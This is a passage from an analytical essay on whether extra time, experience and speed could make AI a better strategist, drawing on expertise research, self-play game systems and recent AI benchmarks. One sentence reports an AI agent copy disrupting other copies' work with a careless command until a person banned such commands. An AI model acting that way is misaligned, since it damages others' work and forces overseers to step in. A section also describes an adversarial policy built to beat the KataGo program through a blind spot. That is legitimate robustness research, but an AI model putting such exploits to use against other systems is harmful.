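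In *Deliberate Practice and Performance*, Macnamara and colleagues (2014) tested the claim with a meta-analysis, combining the results of 88 studies that had measured both how many hours people had practised and how well they performed. The studies had 11,135 participants in total. For each field, they calculated how much of the variance in performance (how much people differ) was associated with differences in practice. They later corrected their figures, and *Is the Deliberate Practice View Defensible?* (Hambrick, Macnamara and Oswald, 2020) gives the new ones.

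| Field | Variance explained, 2014 | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Games | 26% | 24% |
| Music | 21% | 23% |
| Sports | 18% | 20% |
| Education | 4% | 5% |
| Professions | less than 1% | 1% |
| All fields | 12% | 14% |

The low figure for professions is weak evidence against premise 2 because it comes from only seven results and 321 people, who were programmers, military pilots, football referees and insurance sellers. Macnamara and colleagues also rated activities in all the fields by how predictable their surroundings are, which allows a comparison based on much more data. In the 2014 figures, practice explained 24% of the variance in highly predictable activities such as running, 12% in moderately predictable ones such as fencing, and 4% in unpredictable ones such as handling an in-flight emergency.

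Ericsson replied that most of these studies had not measured deliberate practice. Ericsson and Harwell (2019), in *Deliberate Practice and Proposed Limits on the Effects of Practice*, object that the meta-analysis counted hours spent at nursing lectures and even watching sport on television. Deliberate practice, as they define it, requires one person to work on a definite goal, get immediate feedback and try again. A study that filmed children aged seven to nine practising music alone shows why they set these conditions. The children didn't recognise their mistakes, and they hardly improved as they played the piece through a few times.

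Under these stricter rules, only 14 of the 88 studies remained, and practice explained 29% of the variance. Ericsson and Harwell then corrected for people's poor memory of their past practice, which makes the correlation look weaker than it is. The standard correction divides the measured correlation by the square root of the product of the two measures' reliabilities, where a reliability of 1 is perfect. With reliabilities of 0.6 for practice and 0.8 for performance, a correlation of 0.54 becomes 0.78, which when squared gives 61% of the variance.

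Hambrick and colleagues answered that Ericsson had previously put the reliability of such practice estimates at 0.7 to 0.8. At 0.8, the share falls to 46%. They also pointed out that Ericsson had rejected studies, including some of his own, that he used to cite as evidence for deliberate practice. In a further reply, *Given that the detailed original criteria for deliberate practice have not changed*, Ericsson noted that Macnamara and Hambrick had co-written an analysis in which practice-related variables accounted for over half the variance in peak chess ratings. The two sides therefore disagree less about chess than their language suggests, and neither has much evidence about diplomats or generals.

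The dispute also matters less to premise 2 than it first appears, because it concerns why some people are better than others, while premise 2 concerns whether one agent improves as its own experience grows. Hambrick and colleagues stress that everyone could improve enormously with practice even if the people who practised most were no better than the rest. They describe a student who went from repeating 7 random digits to repeating 79 after more than 200 hours of training. But people also differ in how much they learn from an hour of practice. Members of a Buenos Aires chess club who became masters needed between about 3,000 and 23,600 hours of practice to do so. A long-lived agent could therefore waste much of its advantage if it learns badly.

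### When experience does not help

Kahneman and Klein came to the subject from opposite experiences. As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, Kahneman interviewed candidates for officer training and felt certain he could tell how each would do. Figures from the training school showed that his assessments were almost worthless, yet he still felt just as sure about the next candidate. Klein had studied fire crew commanders and expected them to choose between two plans, but they usually considered only one. They recognised the kind of fire in front of them, thought of a plan that suited it, imagined carrying it out, and changed it if they saw a problem. This method worked well under great time pressure.

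Kahneman and Klein expected to disagree about when to trust an expert's intuition, but they agreed on two conditions. There must be stable connections between what the expert can observe and what happens next, and the expert must have had enough practice, with quick and clear feedback, to learn them. Chess meets both conditions, and so does much of firefighting, where a commander who judges a floor safe soon finds out whether it holds. An expert's confidence is a poor guide to whether a judgment is reliable, because a judgment based on a lucky streak can feel the same as one based on skill.

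The psychologist Robin Hogarth called environments kind if people learn the right lessons from experience in them, and wicked if they learn the wrong ones. Learning Spy's *Is teaching a 'wicked' game?* (2015) explains that feedback is accurate and reliable in a kind environment and missing or biased in a wicked one. Hogarth's example of a kind environment is weather forecasting. His best-known example of a wicked one is the ward of an early twentieth-century doctor who was often right about which patients would soon develop typhoid. The doctor checked patients by feeling their tongues, and because he didn't wash his hands in between, he was giving them the disease. Each case seemed to confirm his skill, so more experience would only have made him more confident.

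Long-range political forecasting has neither stable connections nor good feedback. The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent some fifteen years collecting experts' forecasts of strategic and economic events, and published the results in 2005. Kahneman and Klein report that these highly educated and experienced people made no better long-term political forecasts than untrained newspaper readers. They conclude that the task is impossible because history depends too much on accidents. They suggest that the twentieth century would have been very different if the fertilised eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female, but that nobody could say how.

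Tetlock's finding that experts forecast no better than newspaper readers does not establish much by itself, because it has at least two possible explanations. There may be nothing to learn, or experts may struggle to learn because a ten-year forecast gives them a single result, a decade late, with many possible causes. More experience would not help in the first case, but in the second, a patient agent with a perfect memory might still learn something from rare and confusing results.

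Comparisons between people and simple formulas suggest that people miss some of what there is to learn. One review that Kahneman and Klein cite covered 136 studies, mostly in medicine and clinical psychology. The formula was more accurate than the human expert in 63 of them, about equal in 65 and less accurate in 8. In another study, a researcher built a statistical model of how each of 29 clinicians weighed the results of a personality test, and the model almost always diagnosed patients better than the clinician it imitated. The models used no extra information, but they applied the same weights every time. A machine could have this advantage in politics too, wherever weak but real patterns exist. But such formulas are often wrong, and building one takes many similar cases with measurable outcomes, which long-range politics rarely provides. Forecasting contests, which AI systems now enter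 alongside people, avoid part of this difficulty because their questions are mostly about the near future.

One person can have real skill in part of a job and very little in the rest. Auditors who are good at checking unpaid invoices may be much worse at spotting fraud, and financial analysts who can judge a company's prospects may not be able to tell whether its shares are cheap. Kahneman thinks this encourages overconfidence, because success at the short-term parts of a job makes experts more confident about the long-term parts, where they seldom learn that they were wrong.

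### Ageing and outdated experience

People gain experience as their brains age. Psychologists distinguish fluid ability, which people use to solve unfamiliar problems, from crystallised ability, their accumulated knowledge. On average, fluid ability declines from early adulthood, while knowledge keeps growing well into middle age and often beyond. A seventy-year-old strategist may therefore know more than a forty-year-old but find it harder to work through a new problem. Donner and Hardy found that older people's learning curves also had fewer of the joins that suggest a change of method.

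Software does not age as people do, so comparing old people with young ones probably understates what experience alone would do for an AI. Nobody has observed a mind with a thousand years of knowledge and the fluid ability of a 25-year-old.

A study of expert pianists shows how hard it is to separate ageing from experience. Ericsson and Harwell report that the older pianists, aged 52 to 68, had practised alone for an average of 57,739 hours, compared with 17,927 for the young ones. Those who still practised 10 to 15 hours a week played as well as the young pianists on tests of musical skill, but no better. Ageing may have cancelled out the benefit of the 40,000 extra hours, but Ericsson and Harwell prefer the explanation that the pianists had mostly practised to maintain their skill after leaving the academy. Practice over the previous ten years predicted their playing better than practice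 over their whole lives. An AI would avoid the ageing, but it could still gain little from centuries of experience if it only repeated what it already did well.

Even these pianists had little experience compared with the imagined negotiator. A thousand years of work at 2,000 hours a year is two million hours, about 35 times the older pianists' average. Any claim about the effects of that much practice extrapolates far beyond the human evidence.

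Perfect memory creates the opposite problem, since old lessons can stop being true. A negotiator who started a thousand years ago would have spent about 850 of those years in a world without telephones, and many of their lessons would come from negotiating ransoms and royal dowries. Brooker (2019), in *Kindness, Wickedness and Safety*, quotes a later paper by Hogarth and two colleagues that distinguishes the setting in which people learn from the setting in which they use what they learned. When the two don't match, experience can mislead, as when someone relies today on feedback that was accurate in 1500.

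Some lessons last longer than others. The negotiator's knowledge of bluffing may still apply after their knowledge of shipping times has become useless. A long memory is therefore most valuable to an agent that can tell which lessons still apply, the skill Wiener ranked highest in a strategist. Experts sometimes notice that a case fits none of the patterns they know, and Klein regards this as a mark of real expertise. But noticing that an old lesson doesn't apply is easier than knowing what to do instead. Kahneman and Klein give the example of firefighters in a skyscraper whose steel frame has unexpectedly lost its protection against heat. Years of fighting ordinary fires have given them no chance to learn how such a building behaves.

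### Experience in grand strategy

Kahneman and Klein group warfare with poker as activities in which luck matters but good moves reliably improve the odds. Commanders can therefore learn from experience, as Wiener's example of Nelson also suggests, but getting enough practice is difficult. A poker player can play thousands of hands in a month, while a head of government may face one major war in a career, or none.

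Suppose a certain kind of international crisis comes once every 25 years, so a thousand-year-old statesman has seen 40 of them. Standing firm works 60% of the time and compromise 50%, and the statesman has tried each 20 times. There is nearly a one-in-three chance that compromise will have worked at least as often as standing firm, so even after a thousand years the statesman could easily draw the wrong conclusion. After 1,000 trials of each, compromise would almost never do as well. Real crises would be harder to learn from, because the example assumes that every crisis is alike and that the statesman can tell whether the policy caused the result.

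Premise 2 is therefore well supported only where feedback is quick and the rules stay much the same. In such fields experience brings large gains, although they shrink with time unless the learner finds better methods. Machines can sometimes get this kind of feedback very easily, for instance through self-play, in which a system improves by playing against versions of itself. The gains are uncertain where cases are rare, results come slowly or conditions keep changing, and experience there may add more confidence than skill. Much of grand strategy is like this, including choosing allies, deterring enemies and deciding whether to start a war.

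## Machines with more practice than any human

Self-play gives a machine the quick, clear feedback that diplomats and generals rarely get. The system never runs out of opponents, and it learns the result of each game as soon as it ends. Between 2017 and 2019, three such systems got more practice than any person could in a lifetime. Among machines, they provide the most direct test of premise 2, that more experience yields better reasoning and strategy. Today's language models get most of their experience from text that people wrote, and the value of that experience is harder to judge.

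### How self-play works

AlphaZero, a program from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, learned chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) from the rules alone. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, describe how:

1. A neural network with random weights takes a position and produces a probability for each move and a forecast of the result, between −1 for a loss and +1 for a win.
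2. Before each move, the program explores 800 continuations. It favours moves that the network rates highly, that have led to good positions, or that it has seldom tried.
3. The program picks a move, with better odds for those its search visited more often. It chooses the other side's moves in the same way.
4. When the game ends, the program scores it by the rules as −1, 0 or +1.
5. The program adjusts the weights to bring the network's forecasts closer to the actual results, and its move probabilities closer to those the search produced.
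6. The next games use the new weights.

In step 5, the program tries to reduce this quantity:

error = (z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖²

Here z is the actual result and v is the forecast, so the first term grows as the forecast gets worse. The second term compares the network's move probabilities p with the search's probabilities π, and is smallest when they match. The third term discourages very large weights θ, and c sets how strongly it does so.

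The network improves because searching 800 continuations usually finds a better move than its first guess. Training brings its first guess closer to that move, so the next search starts from a better guess. The opponent improves at the same rate, which keeps the games close enough to learn from. But the method needs exact rules to work out where each move leads and to score the result, and nobody can write such rules for an alliance or a war.

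### Three systems and their records

| System and game | Practice | Calendar time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero, chess | 44 million games | 9 hours | 28 wins, 72 draws and no losses against Stockfish |
| AlphaZero, shogi | 24 million games | 12 hours | 90 wins, 2 draws and 8 losses against Elmo |
| AlphaZero, Go | 21 million games | 34 hours | 60 wins and 40 losses against AlphaGo Zero |
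| OpenAI Five, Dota 2 | about 45,000 years of play | 10 months | 2–0 against the world champions |
| AlphaStar, StarCraft II | 971,000 human games to imitate, then play against other agents | 44 days of play | above 99.8% of ranked players |

AlphaZero played these matches against the champion programs Stockfish and Elmo rather than humans, but chess programs had been stronger than the best humans for years. The times for Go come from the first version of the paper. For the final version, VentureBeat reported 13 days of training. DeepMind (2018) reported that AlphaZero took 30 hours, instead of the original 8, to overtake the program that had beaten the Go champion Lee Sedol.

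OpenAI Five learned Dota 2, a video game in which two teams of five try to destroy each other's base. Players see only the part of the map near their own side, and a choice made early in a 45-minute game may not affect the result until much later. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) reports that after beating the champions in April 2019, the system played 7,257 games against the public and won 99.4% of them. People had abandoned 3,140 of the games counted as wins. The system played a reduced version of the game, with 17 of the 117 characters, and followed rules written by its developers for some decisions, such as the order in which to buy equipment. OpenAI (2019) tried training the system on up to 25 characters, but it did not learn the new ones fast enough to reach professional level before the match against the champions.

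StarCraft II, in which each player runs an economy and an army at once, exposed a weakness in simple self-play. Strategy A may beat B and B beat C, while C beats A, so a system that practises only against its latest version can cycle through the same strategies and forget how to beat old opponents. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues (2019) measured this in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*. An agent trained by simple self-play won on average 46% of its games against its most difficult past version, compared with 71% for an agent that also practised against its past versions. Their system, AlphaStar, therefore trained in a league of almost 900 saved players, including some trained only to find weaknesses in the main agents.

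An earlier version of AlphaStar had beaten two professionals five games to none each. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) reports that each agent in that version gained up to 200 years of playing experience in 14 days. One of the professionals then beat a less-trained prototype that had to move a camera to see different parts of the map, as human players do.

### What the totals leave out

OpenAI Five got 45,000 years of Dota 2 practice in ten months from copies playing in parallel. Each game ran at about half normal speed because, as Berner and colleagues explain, the hardware could then handle more than twice as many at once. To average 250 years of play a day at that speed, OpenAI needed roughly 180,000 simultaneous games. The total practice was about 54,000 times as long as the ten months it took, but nothing in the system lived through a long stretch of subjective time.

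More games also brought diminishing returns. Early in training, using eight times as much play for each update to the weights made learning only about 2.5 times as fast, although the researchers expected the benefit to grow later.

OpenAI Five learned very little from each game. A professional who plays eight hours a day for ten years gets the equivalent of 3.3 years of non-stop play, and OpenAI Five had about 13,500 times as much. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the machine, because the professional already knows from childhood how maps, money and opponents work, but OpenAI Five still made poor use of its experience. Reusing the same stretch of play two or three times could halve its rate of learning, whereas a chess player can learn from spending an evening on one lost game. OpenAI acknowledged that the method required "massive amounts of experience", which can be impractical outside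 a game or simulation. It also pointed out that a robotic hand it had trained entirely in simulation could turn a real block.

More practice did not always produce the better player. During the ten months, OpenAI changed the game settings and the network more than twenty times, carrying the old weights over each time. It then trained a new agent from scratch on the final version, using about a fifth of the computing power. After two months, the new agent won over 98% of its games against the original. The new agent benefited from everything the engineers had learned in the meantime. But Berner and colleagues also report that the original agent had levelled off at a lower standard, so some of its old learning may have been holding it back.

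These results strongly support premise 2 for games that a computer can simulate with little computation and score exactly, but they are much weaker evidence for fields with no such simulator. The skill was also narrow, because DeepMind trained a separate AlphaZero for each game. The 44 million games that the chess version played did not improve the Go version.

### The blind spot in Go programs

A machine can have large weaknesses even in a game it has practised millions of times. KataGo, a Go program that learned by self-play, was far stronger than any human when Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an opponent purely to beat it. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* reports that this opponent, trained with less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo, won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings. It still won 72% when KataGo examined ten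 million possibilities before every move.

The opponent played Go badly enough that amateurs could beat it. It lured KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and then captured the whole ring, because KataGo did not detect the danger in time. Strong human players learned the trick and used it to beat several superhuman programs consistently, without a computer's help.

KataGo had probably met very few such positions in self-play, because its opponent rarely steered towards them. The attacker could play as many practice games as it needed against a copy of KataGo, whose weights stayed fixed, so KataGo learned nothing from those games. The attacker had far less experience of Go than KataGo did, but it had far more experience of KataGo, much as Nelson knew the particular navies he was fighting. The result therefore doesn't show that experience is useless.

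The weakness has proved difficult to repair. An earlier attack had tricked KataGo into passing its turn too soon. The researchers stopped that with a hand-written rule, but the same training method then found the ring attack. KataGo's developer later added positions from such attacks to the program's training, which made the attack less successful. However, according to *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024), a further variant still won 56% of its games against the improved program at a high search setting.

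### Experience inherited from text

A language model starts with a record of what other people have learned. Suppose a developer trains one on 15 trillion tokens, close to the 15.5 trillion that the Chinese company Moonshot AI disclosed for its Kimi K2 model in 2025. At three quarters of a word per token, that is about 11 trillion words:

11.25 trillion words ÷ 250 words a minute = 45 billion minutes, or about 86,000 years

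That is how long a person would need to read it all at 250 words a minute without stopping. Someone who reads or hears 30,000 words a day for fifty years takes in about 550 million, so the model gets about 20,000 times as many. The conversion from tokens to words is rough, but even at two words for every five tokens, the reading would take 46,000 years.

Experience requires attempts whose outcomes the agent has learned from, so the figure does not mean that the model has 86,000 years of experience. During this training, the model makes attempts and gets feedback only on predicting the next token. If it reads a diplomat's memoir about a peace conference, training corrects its guesses about the diplomat's words but does not test whether an offer of its own would have been accepted. The diplomat may also have left out what seemed too obvious to write down, or misjudged why the talks succeeded.

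AlphaStar learned both from records and by practice, so the two can be compared. At first it only imitated recordings of human games, mostly by players in the top 22%. Vinyals and colleagues found that this put it above 84% of players, roughly the level of the people it was copying. League practice then raised it above 99.8%. In a simplified test, however, an agent that practised without any human games ended up weaker than the game's own "very easy" computer opponent. The agent would have had to find a long sequence of useful actions by chance before practice could reward them, whereas AlphaStar had already learned strategies worth practising from the recordings.

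Developers now train language models in a similar order. After training them on text, they give the models tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics problems and programming jobs, and strengthen whatever led to success. David Silver, who led the work on AlphaZero, and Richard Sutton, a founder of the field of learning from reward, argue in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) that this kind of learning will eventually dwarf learning from human text, mainly because text contains only what people already know. To find a new theorem or a better material, a system has to try things out and see what happens. They cite DeepMind's AlphaProof, which started from about 100,000 formal proofs written by people and generated 100 million more by working with software that checks each step.

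Silver and Sutton expect future agents to learn over years from a continuous stream of events, with rewards based on measured effects. A health assistant might learn from its user's heart rate and sleep, and a tutor from exam results. This answers the complaint that language models only read about the world. But Silver and Sutton are making a forecast, and their best example comes from mathematics, where a checker can reject a faulty proof at once. An exam result arrives months after the lesson and depends on many things besides the tutor. Agents learning from such rewards would face some of the same problems as the forecasters and doctors in the previous section, though they could collect many more cases.

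### How copies pool what they learn

Machines can combine their experience in a way that people cannot. Suppose a developer runs 1,000 copies of a network with identical weights and gives each a different game. Each copy's results call for slightly different changes to the weights. The developer averages the changes, applies the average to every copy, and each one then carries something from all 1,000 games:

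new weights = old weights − step size × average of the copies' error slopes

An error slope measures how much the error would rise or fall if a weight changed slightly, so subtracting the slope from that weight moves it in the direction that reduces the error.

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, has argued since 2023 that digital minds have a great advantage over biological ones because identical copies can share what they learn. He compares this to 10,000 people who all know something as soon as any one of them learns it. People have to pass on knowledge slowly, in words, and the listener has to work out what to change in a differently wired brain. Two digital copies have the same connections, so a change that is right for one can be copied directly into the other.

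OpenAI Five worked this way. Its games supplied data to up to 1,536 processors, which averaged their proposed changes to the network, and the machines running the games fetched new weights about once a minute. The network had about 159 million weights. At 32 bits per weight, reading them aloud at 39 bits a second, the speech rate that Zheng and Meister cite, would take about four years. Most of those bits are not separate pieces of knowledge, so the comparison exaggerates the machines' advantage over speech, but the advantage is still enormous.

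Pooling works best when the copies all use nearly the same version of the weights. Berner and colleagues found that learning slowed considerably when the games came from weights only about eight versions, or a few minutes, out of date. Learning very different jobs may also require opposite changes to the same weights. Pooled experience still brings the thousand-year negotiator closer than speed alone could, because 1,000 copies can each work for a year and combine what they learn. But no copy would have spent more than a year on any negotiation, so the combined network would have no experience of one lasting centuries.

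### What a model keeps after training

Most of this pooling stops when a developer releases a model. Its weights then usually stay fixed, so many copies can make the same mistake at once. During the Bun port, one copy disrupted the others' work with a careless command. The other copies did not automatically learn from this, so Sumner had to ban such commands.

A released model can still keep experience in its context, the text it can read while it works. It can also write notes to a file and read them later, and the developer can use records of its work to train the next version. The model can use context and notes immediately, but they take up space, and it has to find the relevant note when it needs it. Retraining can turn a lesson into a lasting skill for every copy, but this takes longer, and the developer must be able and allowed to use the records.

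Continual learning means that a system would keep updating its weights as it works without losing what it already knows. The main difficulty is that training on something new can damage older skills, as happened to the StarCraft agents that forgot how to beat past opponents. In *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025), Zweiger, Pari and colleagues tested a model that wrote its own study material from a new passage and trained on it. The model then answered questions about that passage better, but as it worked through more passages, it did worse on the earlier ones. Unless this problem is solved, an agent could work for a century and keep little more than a written record of what it did.

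Keeping a record of earlier work can still help a model a great deal. In July 2026, OpenAI tested its GPT-5.6 Sol model on unfamiliar puzzles. The official test discarded the model's reasoning after every action, and the model scored 7.8%. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised older material instead of cutting it off, the model scored 38.3%, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. The title of OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) mentions only a tripling, so the two figures may not be fully comparable. Either way, the model did much better when it could remember what it had already tried, and it needed no new training.

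### Learning an unfamiliar game

These puzzles come from ARC-AGI-3, a test that the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026 to measure how well AI systems learn in unfamiliar settings. It consists of 135 small turn-based games, all of which people solved without preparation. The games have no instructions, so the player has to work out what each action does and what counts as winning, and then win.

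Scores depend on how few actions a system needs. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* gives the formula for each level:

score = (human actions ÷ AI actions)², up to a maximum of 1

The human action count comes from the second-best of ten first-time players. If that person needs 10 actions, an AI that needs 20 scores 25%, and one that needs 100 scores 1%. A low total can therefore mean that a system failed, or that it succeeded after much trial and error.

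| Date (2026) | Model and conditions | Score |
|---|---|---|
| March | Best leading model, as reported at release | 0.37% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol, official test | 7.8% |
| July | Claude Opus 5, official test | 30.2% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's own test with earlier reasoning kept | 38.3% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra, standard conditions | 62.7% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra, earlier reasoning kept | 99.9% |

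In March, inherited experience was almost no help in these games. In one result from the release, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a game using software written specially for that game, but it scored zero on a game it did not know with the same kind of help.

Six months later, however, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that Astra needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. Astra turned what it observed into compact rules and invented its own shorthand to keep track of the game. At its highest effort setting, it scored 62.7% under standard conditions, where it could carry forward only the notes it chose to write, and 98.6% when its earlier reasoning was preserved. The model was the same in both cases, so more than a third of the maximum score depended on how much of its recent experience it could still use.

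Some of the progress may come from practice on similar puzzles. Anthropic developed Claude Opus 5 after the test's format became public, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*, and could have trained it on similar games. On Witness, a private set of puzzle games, Opus 5 improved much less over its predecessor than on that test. It worked out the hidden rules of a game with common mechanics before making a move, but did worse than the older model on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Astra came out even later, so the same may be true of it.

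Even with that doubt, Astra's result is a reason to reconsider the waste in OpenAI Five's training, because a model that needs an enormous amount of experience beforehand may then learn a new game in about as few moves as a person. This is better evidence for the argument from time and experience than another record number of games, because a strategist also has to cope with situations that nobody has practised. But the puzzles have fixed rules and respond to every move immediately, and a player who makes a mistake can usually try again.

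## Whether more thinking time can replace a better mind

According to premise 3, extra thinking can compensate, or even more than compensate, for limits in the quality of thought. Long multiplication is an everyday example. Few people can multiply 4,738 by 6,295 in their heads, but most can do it in a few minutes with a pencil, because each step is easy and the paper keeps the intermediate results. A dog could not do the multiplication with any amount of time and paper. Whether premise 3 holds for an AI depends on how many of its weaknesses are like a small memory, which time and notes can offset, rather than like the dog's inability to multiply.

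### What limits human thought

The psychologist Nelson Cowan estimated in 2001 that working memory, which holds what a person is thinking about at the moment, has room for about four items when people can't rehearse them or group them into chunks. People also forget most of what they learn. In the 1880s Hermann Ebbinghaus memorised lists of meaningless syllables and later timed how long he took to relearn them. Relearning took 44% less time than the first learning after an hour, about a third less after a day, and only about a fifth less after a month.

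A forty-year career at 2,000 hours a year is 80,000 hours, and people need longer and longer to prepare for it. The economist Benjamin Jones found that the average age at which Nobel laureates and great inventors made their most important contributions rose by about six years over the twentieth century, partly because they spent longer in training. Working together helps, but speech is slow, and the number of possible one-to-one conversations grows much faster than the group, from 45 among ten people to 499,500 among a thousand.

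Writing relieves some of these limits, because notes preserve what people would forget and outlive their author. Computers do arithmetic and searching, while universities and armies divide up work that nobody could finish alone and continue it for centuries. An AI should therefore be compared with a person who has a library and a laptop, which removes much of the advantage of a perfect memory. But someone still has to read the notes. A person has to have two remarks in mind at once to notice that they contradict each other, and having a library doesn't shorten the years of study needed to understand its contents.

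### Three kinds of superintelligence

Bostrom's three forms of superintelligence differ in which human cognitive limits they escape. A speed superintelligence can do everything a human mind can do, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many lesser minds organised so well that they far outperform any existing group across many general fields. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter, roughly as humans are smarter than other animals.

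Suppose three kinds of superintelligence each try to decipher Linear A, a script from Bronze Age Crete that nobody can read. The speed superintelligence does a thousand years of one good scholar's work in a week. It can follow hunches that no human would have time to follow, and use each failure to choose the next. The collective superintelligence sets a million scholars to work on different candidate languages, which works well if one of them would think of the right idea and could test it separately. The quality superintelligence notices a regularity in the inscriptions that none of the million would have thought to look for. All three may still fail, because the surviving inscriptions are few and mostly short.

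Bostrom thought that any of the three could eventually develop the technology to create the other two. If so, a fast mind would only need to be good enough to use its time to design a better one, though some minds clearly are not capable of that.

### A thousand years for a dog, a chimpanzee and a scholar

Vinge asked whether "a thousand years of doggy living" would add up to any human insight. The computer scientist Toby Walsh later made a similar objection using chess. As *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) summarizes it, a dog will never beat a decent human player, however fast it thinks. A dog does not know that the pieces follow rules, so thinking faster would only give it more thoughts unrelated to the game.

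A little probability shows what is wrong with the dog's position. If a mind has a chance p of solving a problem on each independent attempt, then

chance of success within n attempts = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each independent attempt at a problem has a 1% chance of success, a hundred attempts give a 63% chance of at least one success, and 500 give more than 99%. More attempts don't help if the chance on each one is zero. The mind must also be able to recognise the right answer, or it will discard it along with the wrong ones.

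More time might not make up for a chimpanzee's cognitive limits. Tetsuro Matsuzawa, a Japanese primatologist, taught a chimpanzee named Ai to match the numerals 1 to 9 to numbers of objects, but each new numeral took her about as much training as the last. Children also learn their first three or four number words slowly, but then they grasp that each next word means one more. A thousand years of lessons would have taught Ai many more numerals, but perhaps never that rule. Archaeologists in Ivory Coast have found stones that wild chimpanzees used to crack nuts about 4,300 years ago, and chimpanzees there still crack nuts with stones in much the same way. Those years were spread over many short lives, so they don't prove what one long-lived chimpanzee could do, but they give little reason to expect that more time would be enough.

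An able scholar from the year 1250 is in a different position, because everything people have discovered since came from brains like his. His p is above zero for any problem that humans have solved. But a thousand years amounts to only 25 careers of forty years, or about 110 if he works day and night, and far more people than that produced modern mathematics and science. He might well reinvent calculus, which needs only paper, but he could not discover bacteria without a microscope. He would also have no colleagues to catch his mistakes. Vinge thought that after a few thousand years, a mind whose capacity stays the same would look "more like a repeating tape loop than a person".

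A modern mathematician would probably gain more from the same thousand years. She starts with the results and notation that the scholar would have to invent, and she is limited mainly by how much one person can learn in a lifetime. If it takes ten years to reach the frontier of a field, she could master dozens of fields and still have centuries left to look for connections between them, provided she didn't forget the early ones.

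Language models already write proofs and programs, so in those areas they resemble the mathematician more than the dog. But each field needs its own comparison, because an AI can be very good at one kind of problem and have no useful ideas about another.

### Whether some truths are beyond human reach

Philosophers disagree about whether people are themselves in the dog's position towards some truths. Those who think so defend cognitive closure, the view that the makeup of a mind can shut it off from certain ideas permanently. Their argument has three steps:

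1. Every animal can form some concepts and not others. A rat can learn many mazes, but not one in which the correct turns follow the prime numbers.
2. Evolution also shaped the human mind, and it favoured survival and reproduction over a capacity to understand everything.
3. There are therefore probably truths that no human could grasp, however long they thought.

The linguist Noam Chomsky calls questions within human reach "problems" and those beyond it "mysteries". In 1989 the philosopher Colin McGinn argued that the link between brain and consciousness is a mystery in this sense. People know consciousness through introspection and brains through the senses, and neither method reveals both. McGinn thought that neither could give people a concept of whatever connects the two.

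The step from 2 to 3 is the doubtful one. People can state the question about consciousness quite clearly, whereas a rat cannot ask what rule its maze follows. People have also used mathematics to reason successfully about things they cannot picture, such as spaces with a hundred dimensions. To the people working on it, a mystery looks just like a problem that nobody has solved yet.

The physicist David Deutsch takes the opposite view in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011). He holds that people are "universal explainers", able to understand anything that has an explanation. His case runs roughly as follows:

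1. A universal computer can run any program that any other computer can run, given enough time and memory.
2. Such a computer can simulate any physical process, including the workings of any mind.
3. A person with enough paper can carry out the steps of any program.
4. Understanding something means having a good explanation of it, and people can create and improve explanations without any fixed limit.
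5. People can therefore understand anything that any other mind can, given enough time and memory.

Steps 1 to 3 need step 4 to establish the conclusion, because a person can carry out a program without understanding it. Someone who worked through a language model with 175 billion weights by hand, at one multiplication a second and without sleeping, would need about 5,500 years to compute a single token. They would then know the token but very little about why the model produced it. In *Complexity no Bar to AI*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern makes a similar point about an ant with billions of years and galaxies of notebooks. Such an ant might come to understand human civilisation, but the understanding would be in the notebooks rather than the ant. No such ant will ever exist, so what a mind could do with unlimited time may have little bearing on what it can do in practice.

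The argument from time and experience can work on either view. If Deutsch is right, one universal explainer can surpass another only in speed and memory, and the AI in the argument has both advantages. Deutsch finds it reassuring that no machine could have thoughts that are in principle beyond people, but that would be little comfort to someone whose rival understands in an afternoon what would take them 300 years. If McGinn is right, a machine with a different makeup might grasp things that people never could. Its advantage could then be even greater, but it would come from a better mind and not from extra time, since a faster copy of a human brain still couldn't grasp those things.

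Neither view guarantees that a particular AI has the kind of mind humans have. Deutsch himself wrote in 2012 that research had made no progress towards a machine that could create explanations as people do. Even if every human were a universal explainer, an AI without this ability could not make up for it with more thinking time.

A recent proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed, may eventually provide some evidence on whether more thinking time can replace a better mind. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released the proof in November 2026. He had worked on it with Claude for about six weeks, according to Business Today's *Anthropic's Claude AI takes on 167 year old maths mystery*. He wrote that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end, as Eisenstadt and Metz report in *Anthropic researcher claims AI helped solve 150-year-old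 Riemann hypothesis*. The proof is written in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step, and two organisations that work on Lean and its mathematical library certified it the next day. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the proof is about 17 million lines long and quotes the mathematician James Maynard as saying that no human yet fully understands it.

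At ten seconds a line, reading the whole proof would take about 24 working years. That does not make it a mystery in Chomsky's sense, because formal proofs are far longer than ordinary-language versions of the same ideas. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that an earlier AI solution to a geometry problem took 18 pages in ordinary language and 1.2 million lines in Lean, mainly because the Lean version had to derive a known result from scratch. Maynard also made his remark when mathematicians had had only days to study Alpöge's proof.

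### Whether speed counts as intelligence

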